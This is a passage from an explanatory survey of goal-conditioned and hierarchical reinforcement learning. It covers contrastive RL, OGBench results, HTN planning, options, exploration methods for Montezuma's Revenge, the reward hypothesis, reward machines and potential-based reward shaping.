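Their correction uses the same relabelled data to estimate a probability. Of the 1,000 jumps, 100 ended on the far side, which gives the correct value of 0.1 because the falls are counted too. For continuous states, a neural network estimates these probabilities. Its estimates become noisy when it looks far ahead, so Schroecker and Isbell combine it with ordinary TD learning on the original goals. Both estimates tend to be too low, the first because it looks only a limited distance ahead and the second because it seldom encounters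 a reward, so the agent learns from the higher one. Lei and colleagues list several other corrections, but object that these typically need extra networks or planning, which makes training slower and less stable.

### Contrastive reinforcement learning

In 2022, Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues built on the idea of value as probability with *contrastive reinforcement learning* (CRL), which trains its critic without TD learning. Given a state, an action and a list of possible goals, the critic learns to pick out the goal that the agent reached later in the same attempt. The other goals on the list are states from other attempts.

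It consists of two networks. One turns the state and action into a point in an abstract space, and the other turns a goal into a point in the same space. The score f(s, a, g) is higher the closer the two points are, and training reduces

−log [ exp f(s, a, g) / Σ exp f(s, a, g′) ]

where g is the right goal and the sum runs over every goal on the list. With four goals and equal scores, this loss is log 4, or 1.39. If the right goal scores 2 and the others 0, it falls to 0.34.

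A critic that did this perfectly would learn how much more likely the agent is to reach each goal after a given action than in an average attempt. A policy network then learns to choose actions with high scores for the goal it receives. In the ravine, the critic would learn from most jumps to associate jumping with the bottom, so a few lucky landings would do much less harm than under HER. The drawback is that the critic learns what happened under the behaviour that produced the data, which may be far from the best.

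### A thousand layers

Networks in reinforcement learning usually have two to five layers, while large language models have hundreds. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, tested whether CRL benefits from more. They gave the agents no demonstrations, and counted how many of the 1,000 steps in an attempt each agent spent near its goal. These are seven of their ten simulated tasks (the "ant" is a four-legged robot):

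| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Arm, pushing (easy) | 308 | 762 |
| Arm, picking from a bin | 38 | 219 |
| Ant, big maze | 61 | 441 |
| Ant, U5 maze | 1 | 61 |
| Humanoid | 13 | 649 |
| Humanoid, U-shaped maze | 3 | 159 |
| Humanoid, big maze | 0.06 | 59 |

The largest relative gains came on tasks where the shallow network scored close to zero. In the humanoid's big maze, the deep agent scored about a thousand times higher than the shallow one but still spent only 6 per cent of its time near the goal.

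Performance often jumped at a particular network depth. With 4 layers, the humanoid fell over or threw itself at the target, and with 16 it walked upright. In the U-shaped maze, agents with 256 layers learned to vault over the wall, or to sit on it and wriggle across. Wang and colleagues tried 1,024 layers only in this maze. Scores continued to improve, but the policy network became unstable at that depth, so they kept it at 512 layers and used 1,024 only in the critic. Training took 134 hours, compared with about three hours for 4 layers.

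A deeper network could help by collecting better experience or by learning more from the same experience. To separate these effects, Wang and colleagues trained a deep and a shallow network on data collected by a third network, which was either deep or shallow. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collector was deep, but both did badly when it was shallow. Depth therefore helps in both ways, but extra capacity can't make up for missing data about places the agent never visited.

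Soft actor-critic did not improve beyond four layers, with or without HER, so the benefit of depth depends on the learning method. Soft actor-critic still performed at least as well as the 64-layer CRL agent in the two humanoid mazes. When CRL was trained on a fixed dataset, increasing the depth from 4 to 64 layers sharply lowered performance in two of three tests and raised it slightly in the third.

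### OGBench

Learning from a fixed dataset, without any further practice, is called *offline* reinforcement learning. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *OGBench*, built a standard set of tests for goal-conditioned agents that learn this way. It has 85 datasets in eight types of environment:

- three kinds of maze, for a moving point, an ant and a humanoid
- a game in which the ant dribbles a football
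- three tabletop tasks for a robot arm: arranging cubes, operating drawers and windows with locks, and solving a puzzle in which each button also switches its neighbours
- a drawing task with simulated powders such as sand and fire

Each task has five test goals. In the "stitch" mazes, recorded paths are at most four cells long, so the agent has to combine as many as eight of them. The "teleport" mazes contain holes that send the agent to a randomly chosen exit, and one of the exits is a dead end.

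Park and colleagues compared six methods. GCBC imitates the recorded actions. GCIVL and GCIQL estimate the values of the best behaviour that the data support. QRL learns distances between states, on the principle that a detour through a third state is never shorter. CRL is the contrastive method. HIQL uses one policy to propose nearby subgoals and another to reach them (see the next section). The table gives success rates in per cent.

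| Task | GCBC | GCIVL | GCIQL | QRL | CRL | HIQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, giant maze | 1 | 0 | 0 | 68 | 27 | 46 |
| Ant, large maze | 24 | 16 | 34 | 75 | 83 | 91 |
| Ant, large maze, stitch | 3 | 18 | 7 | 18 | 11 | 67 |
| Ant, teleport maze | 26 | 39 | 35 | 35 | 53 | 42 |
| Humanoid, giant maze | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 12 |
| Two cubes | 1 | 36 | 40 | 1 | 10 | 6 |
| Button puzzle, 3 × 3 | 2 | 6 | 95 | 1 | 3 | 12 |

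HIQL leads in most of the mazes, but GCIQL is far better with the robot arm. CRL's score drops from 83 to 11 per cent when it has to join short paths, as expected of a critic that learns only what happened in the data. The teleport maze poses the same problem as the ravine. HIQL scores less than half as high there as in the large maze, which is the same size, and Park and colleagues attribute this to its optimism about lucky outcomes. CRL's score falls less, and it ranks first in the teleport maze.

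Results also depend on the test and the training data. In the large ant maze, GCIQL scored well above QRL on an older test with a single goal, but QRL scored higher with five goals. When the training data came from a robot that moved a cube expertly, with no random error in its movements, success fell from 99 to 6 per cent. Flawless demonstrations leave out the states that follow a mistake, so an agent can't learn from them how to recover.

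By 2026 researchers had made progress on some of the hardest tasks. *Adaptive Coarse-to-Fine Subgoal Refinement for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a method that proposes coarse subgoals and then refines them scored 42 per cent in the giant humanoid maze, compared with 12 per cent for HIQL. Every method in that comparison scored 0 in the stitch version of the same maze. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) compares 13 methods goal by goal. Six of them succeed at least 93 per cent of the time on one single-cube goal, but none succeeds more than 9 per cent of the time on one goal in the large humanoid maze.

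Some OGBench scores don't measure the ability to reach many goals. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026), for example, uses "singletask" versions, which fix one goal and add an ordinary reward for it. An agent can do well on these without being able to accept any other goal.

### What a goal state leaves out

A goal in OGBench is one complete state, down to the angle of every joint, which is usually more detail than people care about. HER's goals are looser, and in the robot tasks they specify only where the object should be. Both kinds of goal describe a single moment and leave open how the agent gets there, so the humanoid that vaulted over the wall reached its goal just as fully as one that walked round it.

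Defining a goal as a state to reach rules out many ordinary instructions. "Deliver the parcel without crossing the wet floor" ends in the same state as "deliver the parcel", unless the floor leaves a mark. "Show the parcel to the guard, then deliver it" also ends in that state. "Keep the battery above 20 per cent" is a worse fit, because the agent never finishes. If the attempt ends as soon as the condition holds, a robot with a full battery succeeds before doing anything.

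A designer can avoid some of these problems by adding memory to the state. If the state includes the fact "the robot has crossed the wet floor", the first instruction becomes an ordinary goal, to have the parcel delivered with that fact still false. The second instruction needs a fact that records the visit to the guard. But the designer has to think of each fact before training, and an agent that has never had to track wet floors can't start tracking them when somebody mentions one. Temporal logic and reward machines, which a later section explains, provide a systematic way to write such instructions and determine what the agent has to remember.

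## How do agents reach distant goals?

When a goal is hundreds of steps away, the agent has far more sequences of actions to choose from. If it learns from reward, it also has to work out which early actions led to a reward that came much later. The table shows how both difficulties grow for an agent with four actions in every state.

| Steps to the goal | Possible action sequences | Value at the start of a final reward of 1 (γ = 0.99) | Successful runs before Q-learning credits the first action |
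|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,024 | 0.96 | 5 |
| 20 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 0.83 | 20 |
| 100 | 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ | 0.37 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 1.1 × 10⁶⁰² | 0.00004 | 1,000 |

The last column applies to an agent that starts with every value in its table at zero, takes the same route in every run and doesn't use replay. An agent can avoid this delay by waiting for the full return, but it can't tell from the return which actions produced it. If each of 100 actions independently adds or subtracts one point, one action accounts for just 1 per cent of the variance in the total.

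Dividing the task reduces both problems. An agent that can split a 20-step task into four stages of five steps has at most 4 × 1,024 = 4,096 sequences to consider, instead of about a trillion. It can also learn something at the end of each stage. But a person or an algorithm has to find suitable stages.

### Hierarchical task networks

In planning, people usually supply the stages. A *hierarchical task network* (HTN) is a collection of tasks with constraints, for example on their order. Some tasks are ordinary actions. The others are *compound* tasks, and a *method* gives one way to break a compound task into smaller ones. The corridor robot needs four methods:

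- To deliver the parcel to a cell, go to the parcel, pick it up, go to that cell and put it down.
- To go to a cell further right, move right, then go to that cell.
- To go to a cell further left, move left, then go to that cell.
- To go to the cell where the robot already is, do nothing.

The planner starts with "deliver the parcel to cell 4" and replaces compound tasks until only actions remain:

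1. Go to cell 2, pick up, go to cell 4, put down.
2. Move right, pick up, go to cell 4, put down.
3. Move right, pick up, move right, move right, put down.

Only one method applies at each point, so the planner never tries an alternative. In a corridor of 1,000 cells, its work would be proportional to the length of the plan. Methods like these explain SHOP2's near-perfect result in the 2002 competition. *SHOP2* traces the approach to the 1970s and lists applications in production scheduling, crisis management and spacecraft operations.

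Tasks can also express instructions that a goal state leaves out. *Complexity Results for HTN Planning* (Erol, Hendler and Nau, 1994) gives the example of a round trip to New York, which ends where it began. An HTN planner also accepts only plans that its methods can produce. If the goal is to be in New York, a STRIPS planner might produce a plan in which somebody without a driving licence takes lessons first, while an HTN method can require the traveller to have a licence already.

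### Why HTN planning is undecidable

Erol and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide for every HTN problem whether a plan exists.

Their proof uses *context-free grammars*, sets of rules for rewriting symbols. For example, the rules S → ab and S → aSb produce ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on. Methods can imitate these rules, with compound tasks in place of S and actions in place of the letters.

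The planner receives two tasks, one for each of two grammars, and may interleave their actions. Whenever the first grammar produces a letter, its action makes true a fact that represents that letter. The second grammar must then produce the same letter, using an action that requires this fact and removes it. Another fact forces the two to take turns. Both tasks can finish only if the grammars have produced the same word, and no algorithm can decide for every pair of grammars whether they have a word in common.

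The number of states is finite. In STRIPS planning, a shortest plan never visits the same state twice, so its length is limited. An HTN can require the agent to pass through the same state many times, so this limit does not apply.

Planning becomes decidable again if methods can't call themselves, directly or through other methods. It is also decidable if all tasks have a fixed order, because the planner can no longer interleave them. *On the Decidability of HTN Planning with Task Insertion* identifies another decidable case, in which the planner may add actions that no method calls for. Fixing the order works well in practice, although it can rule out plans that need interleaving. *Grounded (Lifted) Linearizer at the IPC 2023* describes a planner that converts partially ordered problems into totally ordered ones. The planner won two of the 2023 competition's tracks for partially ordered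 problems.

Lauer, Zhang and colleagues, in *I Always Told My Mom That Order Is Overrated*, remove all ordering constraints. They prove that deciding whether a plan exists is then PSPACE-complete, as it is for STRIPS. The paper won the Best Student Paper Award at ICAPS 2026.

Without ordering constraints, the methods determine only how many times each action occurs. In the corridor, they might call for one move from each of cells 1, 2 and 3, a pick-up in cell 2 and a put-down in cell 4. The preconditions then allow only one order. Linear equations can express these counts. Any part of a plan that starts and ends in the same state is a loop, which the planner can move or repeat as long as the totals stay correct. Lauer and colleagues use these facts to show that every solvable problem has a plan of at most exponential length. A program can check candidate plans one action at a time, storing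 only the current state and the counts, so it needs only polynomial memory.

Unordered networks can still express more than STRIPS. For example, they can require a truck to make as many return trips as outbound trips, however many that is. STRIPS can't express this because its finite set of facts can only count up to a fixed limit. The lower complexity is a worst-case result, and the paper does not test whether it leads to faster planners.

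### Options and the four rooms

Reinforcement learning can use larger steps too. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, define an *option* by three parts:

- a set of states in which the agent can start it
- a policy that chooses actions while it runs
- the probability of stopping in each state

An agent could start an option for opening a door wherever there is a door, reach for and turn the handle, and stop once the door is open. A single action is an option that always stops after one step.

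To learn when to use an option o, the agent changes the Q-learning target to

r + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′)

where k is the number of steps the option took, r is the discounted reward it collected, and s′ is the state where it stopped. If an option takes ten steps at γ = 0.9, one update carries value back ten steps, multiplied by 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35.

Sutton and colleagues tested options in a grid of four rooms connected by four hallway cells. Each move went in the intended direction two times in three, and otherwise in one of the other three directions. They gave the agent two options in each room, one for each exit, along with accurate models of where these options led.

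When the goal was in a hallway, value iteration using these options found a complete optimal policy in two sweeps, while with single moves the values had spread only two cells from the goal. When the goal was in the middle of a room, the hallway options alone could not reliably reach it. A planner with both options and single moves spread values cell by cell until they reached a hallway, then room by room, and closely approximated the values everywhere by the fourth sweep.

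A Q-learner with the hallway options also reached the goal much sooner, even in its first run. But when the goal was inside a room, a Q-learner that had only these options and no single moves did worse in the long term than an ordinary Q-learner. Options speed up learning only if they lead somewhere useful, and people had chosen where these ones led.

### Feudal learning and MAXQ

Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton proposed feudal reinforcement learning in 1993. A manager sets subgoals for a worker, and the worker earns reward for reaching them, even if the subgoals don't help the manager. The worker can therefore learn to cross a room before the manager has learned which room to visit. The manager learns from the task's own reward and makes fewer, larger decisions. In systems with more levels, a manager can also be a worker for the level above.

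Thomas Dietterich's *MAXQ* (2000) splits the value function to match a hierarchy of subtasks:

Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a)

V(a, s) is the expected return while the agent carries out subtask a from state s. C(i, s, a) is the expected return from the end of a until the parent task i is finished. Suppose each step in the corridor gives a reward of −1. If V is −2 for fetching the parcel and C is −3 for completing the delivery afterwards, the total is −5.

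This separation lets subtasks share what they learn and ignore irrelevant facts. In Dietterich's test, a taxi on a small grid used the same navigation subtask to fetch a passenger and to deliver them. Navigation doesn't depend on where the passenger wants to go next, so MAXQ needed 632 stored values, compared with 3,000 for ordinary Q-learning.

The drawback is that the agent learns each subtask without regard to the larger goal. If the subtask is to leave a room, the agent will choose the nearest door, even if the other door leads to the goal much sooner. The designer also has to write the hierarchy, as in HTN planning.

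### Can an agent discover its own subgoals?

One early method looked for *bottlenecks*, states that appear often in successful runs, such as doorways. Another lets a higher level propose any state as a subgoal and learn which proposals work. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Hindsight* (Levy, Platt and Saenko, 2018) combines this with hindsight relabelling. If the lower level misses its subgoal, the higher level learns as if it had proposed the state that the lower level reached, so it can learn before the lower level is reliable.

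In a corridor of nine cells, an agent with two levels of subgoals succeeded almost every time after three training runs, while an ordinary Q-learner needed eight. The comparison favours the hierarchical agent because the Q-learner did not replay its steps. As with Dyna, replaying a successful run backwards can update the value estimates all the way back to the start in one pass.

The *option-critic* method, which Pierre-Luc Bacon and colleagues published in 2017, instead learns the options' policies and stopping probabilities by following the gradient of the return, but it often loses the benefit of having options. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, describes agents that switch options at almost every step and others that use a single option for the whole task. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) points out that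 both amount to ordinary reinforcement learning, since the agent either chooses every action separately or follows one policy throughout.

*Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) explains that options tend to disappear because single actions are enough to solve any MDP optimally. An agent that can switch at every step can always imitate one that can't, so maximising the return gives it no reason to commit. The bold agents in Tileworld benefited from commitment, but only because planning took time.

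*When Waiting is not an Option* (2017) therefore adds a *deliberation cost* for switching. If the current option is worth 0.50 and another is worth 0.52, a cost of 0.05 makes the agent stay with the current one. In one test, an agent trained with this cost used each option for longer and switched mostly at intersections. But the cost has little effect if it is too low, and if it is too high the agent can end up using a single option throughout. *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (2026) still describes the cost as hard to tune, and proposes calculating it from the difference in value between the current option and the best alternative.

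### Where does the benefit of hierarchy come from?

*Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (Nachum, Tang and colleagues, 2019) compared hierarchical and ordinary agents on four tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot had to get through a maze or push blocks. The hierarchical agents did well, while the ordinary agents made almost no progress. In HIRO, the strongest hierarchical method, the higher level set a new target position every ten steps.

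To separate learning from exploration, Nachum and colleagues trained an ordinary agent on data that came 30 per cent from the hierarchical agent's experience and the rest from its own attempts. The agent used *multi-step rewards*, which add up several real rewards before relying on an estimated value and so carry information back several steps at once. It performed about as well as the hierarchical agent on three tasks and slightly worse on the fourth. Multi-step rewards had not helped without the hierarchical agent's experience.

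They then tried two ways of getting good experience without a hierarchy. One alternated between an agent that sought the task's reward and another that practised reaching random positions. The other switched at random among five agents that all sought the task's reward. Each matched the hierarchical agent on three of the four tasks. Keeping the same agent in control for several steps usually worked better than switching at every step, because consistent behaviour takes the robot further from where it started.

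The experiments suggest that hierarchy helped on these tasks mainly by improving exploration, though they don't rule out other benefits elsewhere. All the hierarchies had two levels, and nobody tested whether the skills transferred to new tasks. The designers also gave the agents positions as ready-made subgoals, which solved part of the problem of finding useful ones.

### Montezuma's Revenge

The Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* became the standard test of exploration because random play almost never earns a point. To reach the key in the first room, the player has to cross ledges, climb ladders and a rope, and avoid a rolling skull. Like DQN, MuZero scored 0, because planning with a learned model doesn't help an agent that has never found a reward.

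An *intrinsic reward* is a bonus that the learning program generates itself, often for reaching something unfamiliar. The simplest version is proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of earlier visits to the state. Screen images rarely repeat exactly, so Marc Bellemare and colleagues (2016) replaced N with a *pseudo-count*. A model gives each image a probability ρ, which rises to ρ′ after the model has trained on that image once more. If these probabilities came from ordinary counts, N would be

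ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

For example, a rise from 2 per cent to 2.97 per cent gives N = 2, as if the agent had seen the image twice in 100 frames. With this bonus, a DQN agent reached a score of about 3,400 and explored 15 of the 24 rooms in the first level, compared with two rooms without it.

*Random network distillation* (RND), which Yuri Burda and colleagues introduced in 2018, rewards an agent for reaching unfamiliar screens without counting visits. One network has fixed random weights, and a second learns to predict the first network's output for each screen. The second network makes larger errors on unfamiliar screens, and the agent receives the error as a bonus. Earlier methods rewarded errors in predicting the *next* screen, which could trap an agent in front of a television showing random noise. RND avoids much of this problem because its prediction target depends only on the current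 screen. An agent trained with PPO and this bonus averaged 8,152 points, compared with about 2,500 for PPO alone.

A bonus can still disappear too soon. An agent may use up the bonus near one doorway, spend a long time elsewhere, and forget how to return to the unexplored area behind that doorway. Random actions also make it harder to return. If 5 per cent of actions are random, the chance of completing a 100-step route without one is only 0.6 per cent.

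*Go-Explore*, which Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues introduced in 2019, separates returning from exploring. It groups similar screens into *cells* by shrinking the images, and stores a saved game for each cell it has reached. It then repeats these steps:

1. Choose a stored cell, favouring less explored ones.
2. Load its saved game.
3. Take random actions from there.
4. Store any new cells, and any better routes to old ones.

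After exploration, a second phase trains a network on the best routes and adds some randomness to the game so that the network can't rely on memorising button presses.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| DQN | 0 |
| Pseudo-counts | about 3,400 |
| Human tester | about 4,750 |
| RND | 8,152 |
| Agent57 | about 9,400 |
| Go-Explore, cells from shrunken images | over 43,000 |
| Go-Explore, cells designed for the game | over 650,000 |

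These scores come from different amounts of play and slightly different rules. The agent in the last row also used knowledge of the game, such as the room number and the keys held. One of its runs scored almost 18 million, compared with the human record of 1.2 million.

Loading saved games gives Go-Explore a large advantage. In the 20-state chain described earlier, an agent acting at random needs millions of steps to finish. If it could reload its furthest state after each mistake, it would need only about 40 steps, or two tries per state on average. A physical robot can't undo a fall this way. In 2021 Ecoffet and colleagues presented a version that learns to return to stored cells instead of loading them. It averaged about 98,000 points with cells designed for the game, so saved games are not essential, but the version that used them scored much higher.

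### Does hierarchy help when there is nothing to explore?

OGBench provides another way to test the benefits of hierarchy. Its agents learn from fixed recordings and never explore, so exploration can't explain differences in their performance. HIQL and GCIVL learn values in nearly the same way, but only HIQL has a separate policy for choosing subgoals. HIQL succeeded almost six times as often as GCIVL in the large ant maze and almost four times as often in the stitch version.

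A likely explanation is that small errors in the value function matter less when the agent compares states that are far apart. With γ = 0.99, a state 100 steps from the goal has a value of 0.370. Moving one step closer raises this by only 0.004, so an estimation error of 0.02 can easily make a wrong move look better. Reaching a subgoal 25 steps closer raises it by 0.106. Once HIQL chooses that subgoal, the lower policy only has to measure progress over a short distance.

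Seohong Park and colleagues' *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) supports this explanation. They trained agents on datasets of up to a billion steps and found that standard methods stopped improving well before they solved the hardest tasks. Multi-step rewards and subgoals, which both shorten the distance over which the agent has to learn, helped considerably more than extra data alone. Nachum and colleagues' conclusion therefore doesn't extend to learning from recorded data, where shortening that distance is valuable in itself.

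An agent can use subgoals in training without needing a hierarchy afterwards. *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping* (2025) uses subgoals to train a single policy, which learns to choose the actions that would be best for reaching a suitable nearby state. Once trained, the policy receives only the final goal and doesn't generate any subgoals.

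## Can a reward express the goal that was meant?

An agent that maximises its reward perfectly is only as useful as the reward itself. In 2004 Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that any goal or purpose can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. The computer scientist John McCarthy defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) argue in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that if he and Sutton are both right, solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build artificial intelligence.

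David Silver and colleagues made the stronger claim in *Reward is enough* (2021) that maximising reward is enough to produce most or all of the abilities that researchers study in natural and artificial intelligence, such as perception, language and social skills, without a separate goal for each. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022) that a single number represents several competing objectives poorly, and argued for rewards with several components. The claim about abilities is hard to test, but mathematicians can check whether every goal has a reward that expresses it.

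### Tasks that no reward captures

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and can communicate it to a learning agent, Bob, only through reward. Alice can define the task in three ways:

- a set of acceptable policies
- a ranking of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked
- a ranking of *trajectories*, sequences of states and actions, which lets her ask for the goal within 30 steps or, failing that, a halfway point within 20

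The reward has to be *Markov*, meaning that it depends only on the latest step. If Alice's task is a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories, the reward expresses it when the returns from the starting state give the same ranking. If her task is a set of acceptable policies, they must all tie for the highest return. Abel and colleagues prove that each of these three kinds of task includes some that no Markov reward can express.

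Their example has two states and two actions. Suppose a robot goes back and forth between rooms A and B, starting in A, and presses button 1 or button 2 in each. Call its four policies 11, 12, 21 and 22, with the button for room A first. Alice accepts every policy except 22. If the robot's button in room A earns a and its button in room B earns b, its return is

(a + γb) / (1 − γ²)

Any reward that makes the three acceptable policies equally good also makes the bad one, policy 22, optimal. Policies 11 and 12 differ only in room B, so they tie only if both buttons there earn the same. Likewise, policies 11 and 21 tie only if both buttons in room A earn the same. If all three tie, the choice of button makes no difference in either room, so policy 22 has the same return as the others.

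Alice can avoid this problem if she only needs the acceptable policies to earn a higher return than the bad one. If she gives a reward of 1 for pressing button 1 in either room, the returns at γ = 0.9 are 10 for policy 11, 5.3 for 12, 4.7 for 21 and 0 for 22.

Now suppose she wants the robot to press a different button in each room, so only 12 and 21 are acceptable. Whatever the rewards, the returns of 12 and 21 add up to the same total as those of 11 and 22, because each pair uses every button once in each room. The two acceptable policies therefore can't both have higher returns than the two unacceptable ones. A similar problem affects the instruction "always move in the same direction" on a grid, if Alice doesn't mind which direction, because whether an action is right in one cell depends on what the agent does in the others.

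Abel and colleagues also sampled random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most of them with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no reward that could express them, and sets of very different policies were the hardest to express. The paper includes an algorithm that finds a suitable reward in polynomial time or reports that none exists. But Alice needs to know which environment Bob will be in, because some tasks have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

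### Five conditions on a goal

Bowling and colleagues asked what a goal must be like for a reward to express it. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between *histories*, which are records of everything the agent observes and does, and between lotteries over histories. Four of their conditions come from the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s:

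- *Completeness*: for any two lotteries, the designer prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: a designer who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- *Independence*: a designer who prefers A to B still does so when an equal chance of C is mixed into both.
- *Continuity*: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.

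Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences meet these conditions exactly when it is possible to assign each history a number, its *utility* u, such that the designer always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility. Each step's reward could then be the change in utility it causes. But calculating that change may require the whole history, so this reward may not be Markov.

The fifth condition, *temporal γ-indifference*, removes the need to remember. Suppose two possible futures, A and B, both begin with the same extra step t. That step may shrink the difference between them by a factor γ(t), but it may not change the difference in any other way:

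u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) [ u(A) − u(B) ]

Rearranging this shows that u(t, then A) − γ(t)u(A) is the same for every future A. If r(t) stands for this constant,

u(t, then A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A)

The utility of a history is therefore the reward for its first step plus the discounted utility of the rest. Applying this rule at each step gives the return. The discount factor may differ from step to step and can equal 1. Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward can express a set of preferences if and only if the preferences meet all five conditions.

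Alice wants the robot to press different buttons in rooms A and B, which breaks the fifth condition. If the robot presses button 1 in room A, she prefers button 2 in room B, but if it presses button 2 in room A, she prefers button 1 in room B. The first step reverses her preference, while the condition only allows the preference to shrink.

The theorem settles the hypothesis by stating exactly which goals the hypothesis covers. It does not establish whether people's goals meet the five conditions. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts the theorem within these limits, but argues that open-ended evolution is a kind of goal-directed behaviour that the hypothesis was not designed to capture.

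### Which goals break the conditions?

Limits on risk can violate independence. Suppose a designer wants the fastest delivery that breaks at most one parcel in 20 on average. Running breaks one in ten, so the designer prefers the robot to walk. If a coin toss first decides whether the delivery takes place, running breaks an average of one parcel in every 20 tosses. That is within the limit, so the designer now prefers running. Independence rules out this switch because the coin toss affects both options equally. Bowling and colleagues show that such goals can violate continuity too. With a Markov reward, the designer would have to set a penalty for each broken parcel instead of a limit.

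*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) raises a more philosophical objection to completeness. It draws on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who argues that some things can be compared only in a particular respect. A stick may be longer or heavier than a billiard ball, but it isn't simply "greater". Happiness and justice may be incomparable in the same way.

Incomparability differs from indifference. Someone indifferent between two jobs will take whichever pays slightly more, but someone who can't compare a career in law with one in music may still be unable to choose after a small pay rise for the lawyer. A reward puts both careers on the same scale, so it can represent indifference but not incomparability. An agent has to act in either case, but its action doesn't show that one outcome was better. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan want researchers to recognise what they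 assume about a goal when they write down a reward, not to abandon rewards.

A reward can express other goals if the state includes more of the history. If the robot's state includes the last button it pressed, Alice can give a reward of 1 whenever it presses a different one. Bowling and colleagues give an example that involves risk. An agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random, then chooses whether to receive 0 or 1 next. A designer who strongly dislikes variation wants the total to be 1 every time, so the agent should choose the opposite of what it received first. It can do this only if its state includes the first reward.

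Adding memory to the state can't repair a failure of completeness or independence, because those conditions concern the designer's preferences, not what the agent remembers. It can also make learning harder. If the state includes the entire history, the agent has far more states to learn about and never sees the same one twice in a run. A practical method has to find a small memory that is enough for the task.

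### Temporal logic and reward machines

*Linear temporal logic* adds words about time to ordinary logic. "Next" refers to the following step, "always" to every step, and "eventually" to at least one. "A until B" means that B happens at some point and A is true at every step before then. These words can express the instructions that a goal state leaves out:

| Instruction | In temporal logic |
|---|---|
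| Deliver the parcel without crossing the wet floor | (not on the wet floor) until delivered |
| Show the parcel to the guard, then deliver it | (not delivered until shown) and eventually delivered |
| Keep the battery above 20 per cent | always (battery above 20 per cent) |

Each formula is either true or false for a whole trajectory, and the agent maximises the probability that it is true.

A *reward machine* keeps the numerical reward and adds a small memory. Toro Icarte and Klassen (2020), in *Reward Machines*, describe it as a finite state machine that the agent can inspect. The designer supplies detectors for events such as "delivered". Each event can move the machine to a new state, which determines how it rewards later steps. Here is one for the instruction about the guard:

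| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not shown | The guard sees the parcel | Shown | 0 |
| Not shown | The robot delivers the parcel | Failed | 0 |
| Shown | The robot delivers the parcel | Finished | 1 |

The reward isn't Markov in the robot's own state, because the same delivery earns 1 or 0 depending on what happened earlier. It becomes Markov if the agent's state also includes the state of the machine, so ordinary Q-learning works again. In the corridor, the two unfinished machine states double the number of states from 20 to 40. The agent can also work out what each real step would have earned in every machine state and learn from all of these results at once. Hindsight experience replay reuses steps for different goals in much the same way.

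Like STRIPS, a reward machine can count only up to a fixed limit. *Counting Reward Automata* (2023) adds counters for tasks that need more.

Temporal logic and reward machines each fail to express some goals. Suppose a robot delivers its parcel with probability p at each step. The formula "eventually delivered" is certain to come true for any p above 0, however small, and never comes true at p = 0. A discounted reward can't reproduce this jump, because a small change in p changes the return only slightly. But a formula that is only true or false can't specify that three deliveries are better than two and two better than one. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying objectives and concludes that none is both highly expressive and easy to optimise with current methods.

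### Which extra rewards are safe?

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare a reward to a sentence and treat the reward's ranking of policies as its meaning. Different rewards can have the same meaning, just as "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat fled from the dog" can describe the same event. This is useful for reward shaping, where the designer wants to add rewards without changing the best policy.

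Suppose the corridor robot has no parcel and earns 1 for reaching cell 4, with γ = 0.9. To help it learn, the designer adds a bonus of 1 for every move to the right. Going straight to cell 4 now earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 × 2, or about 3.5. But a robot that alternates right and left forever, starting with right, earns 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3, so the best policy never reaches the goal.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to avoid this in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and adds this bonus to a step from s to s′:

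F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole run, each potential after the first appears twice, once added and once subtracted with the same discount. Everything cancels except −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state, so the bonuses change the return of every policy by the same amount. (The potential must be 0 once the task is over.)

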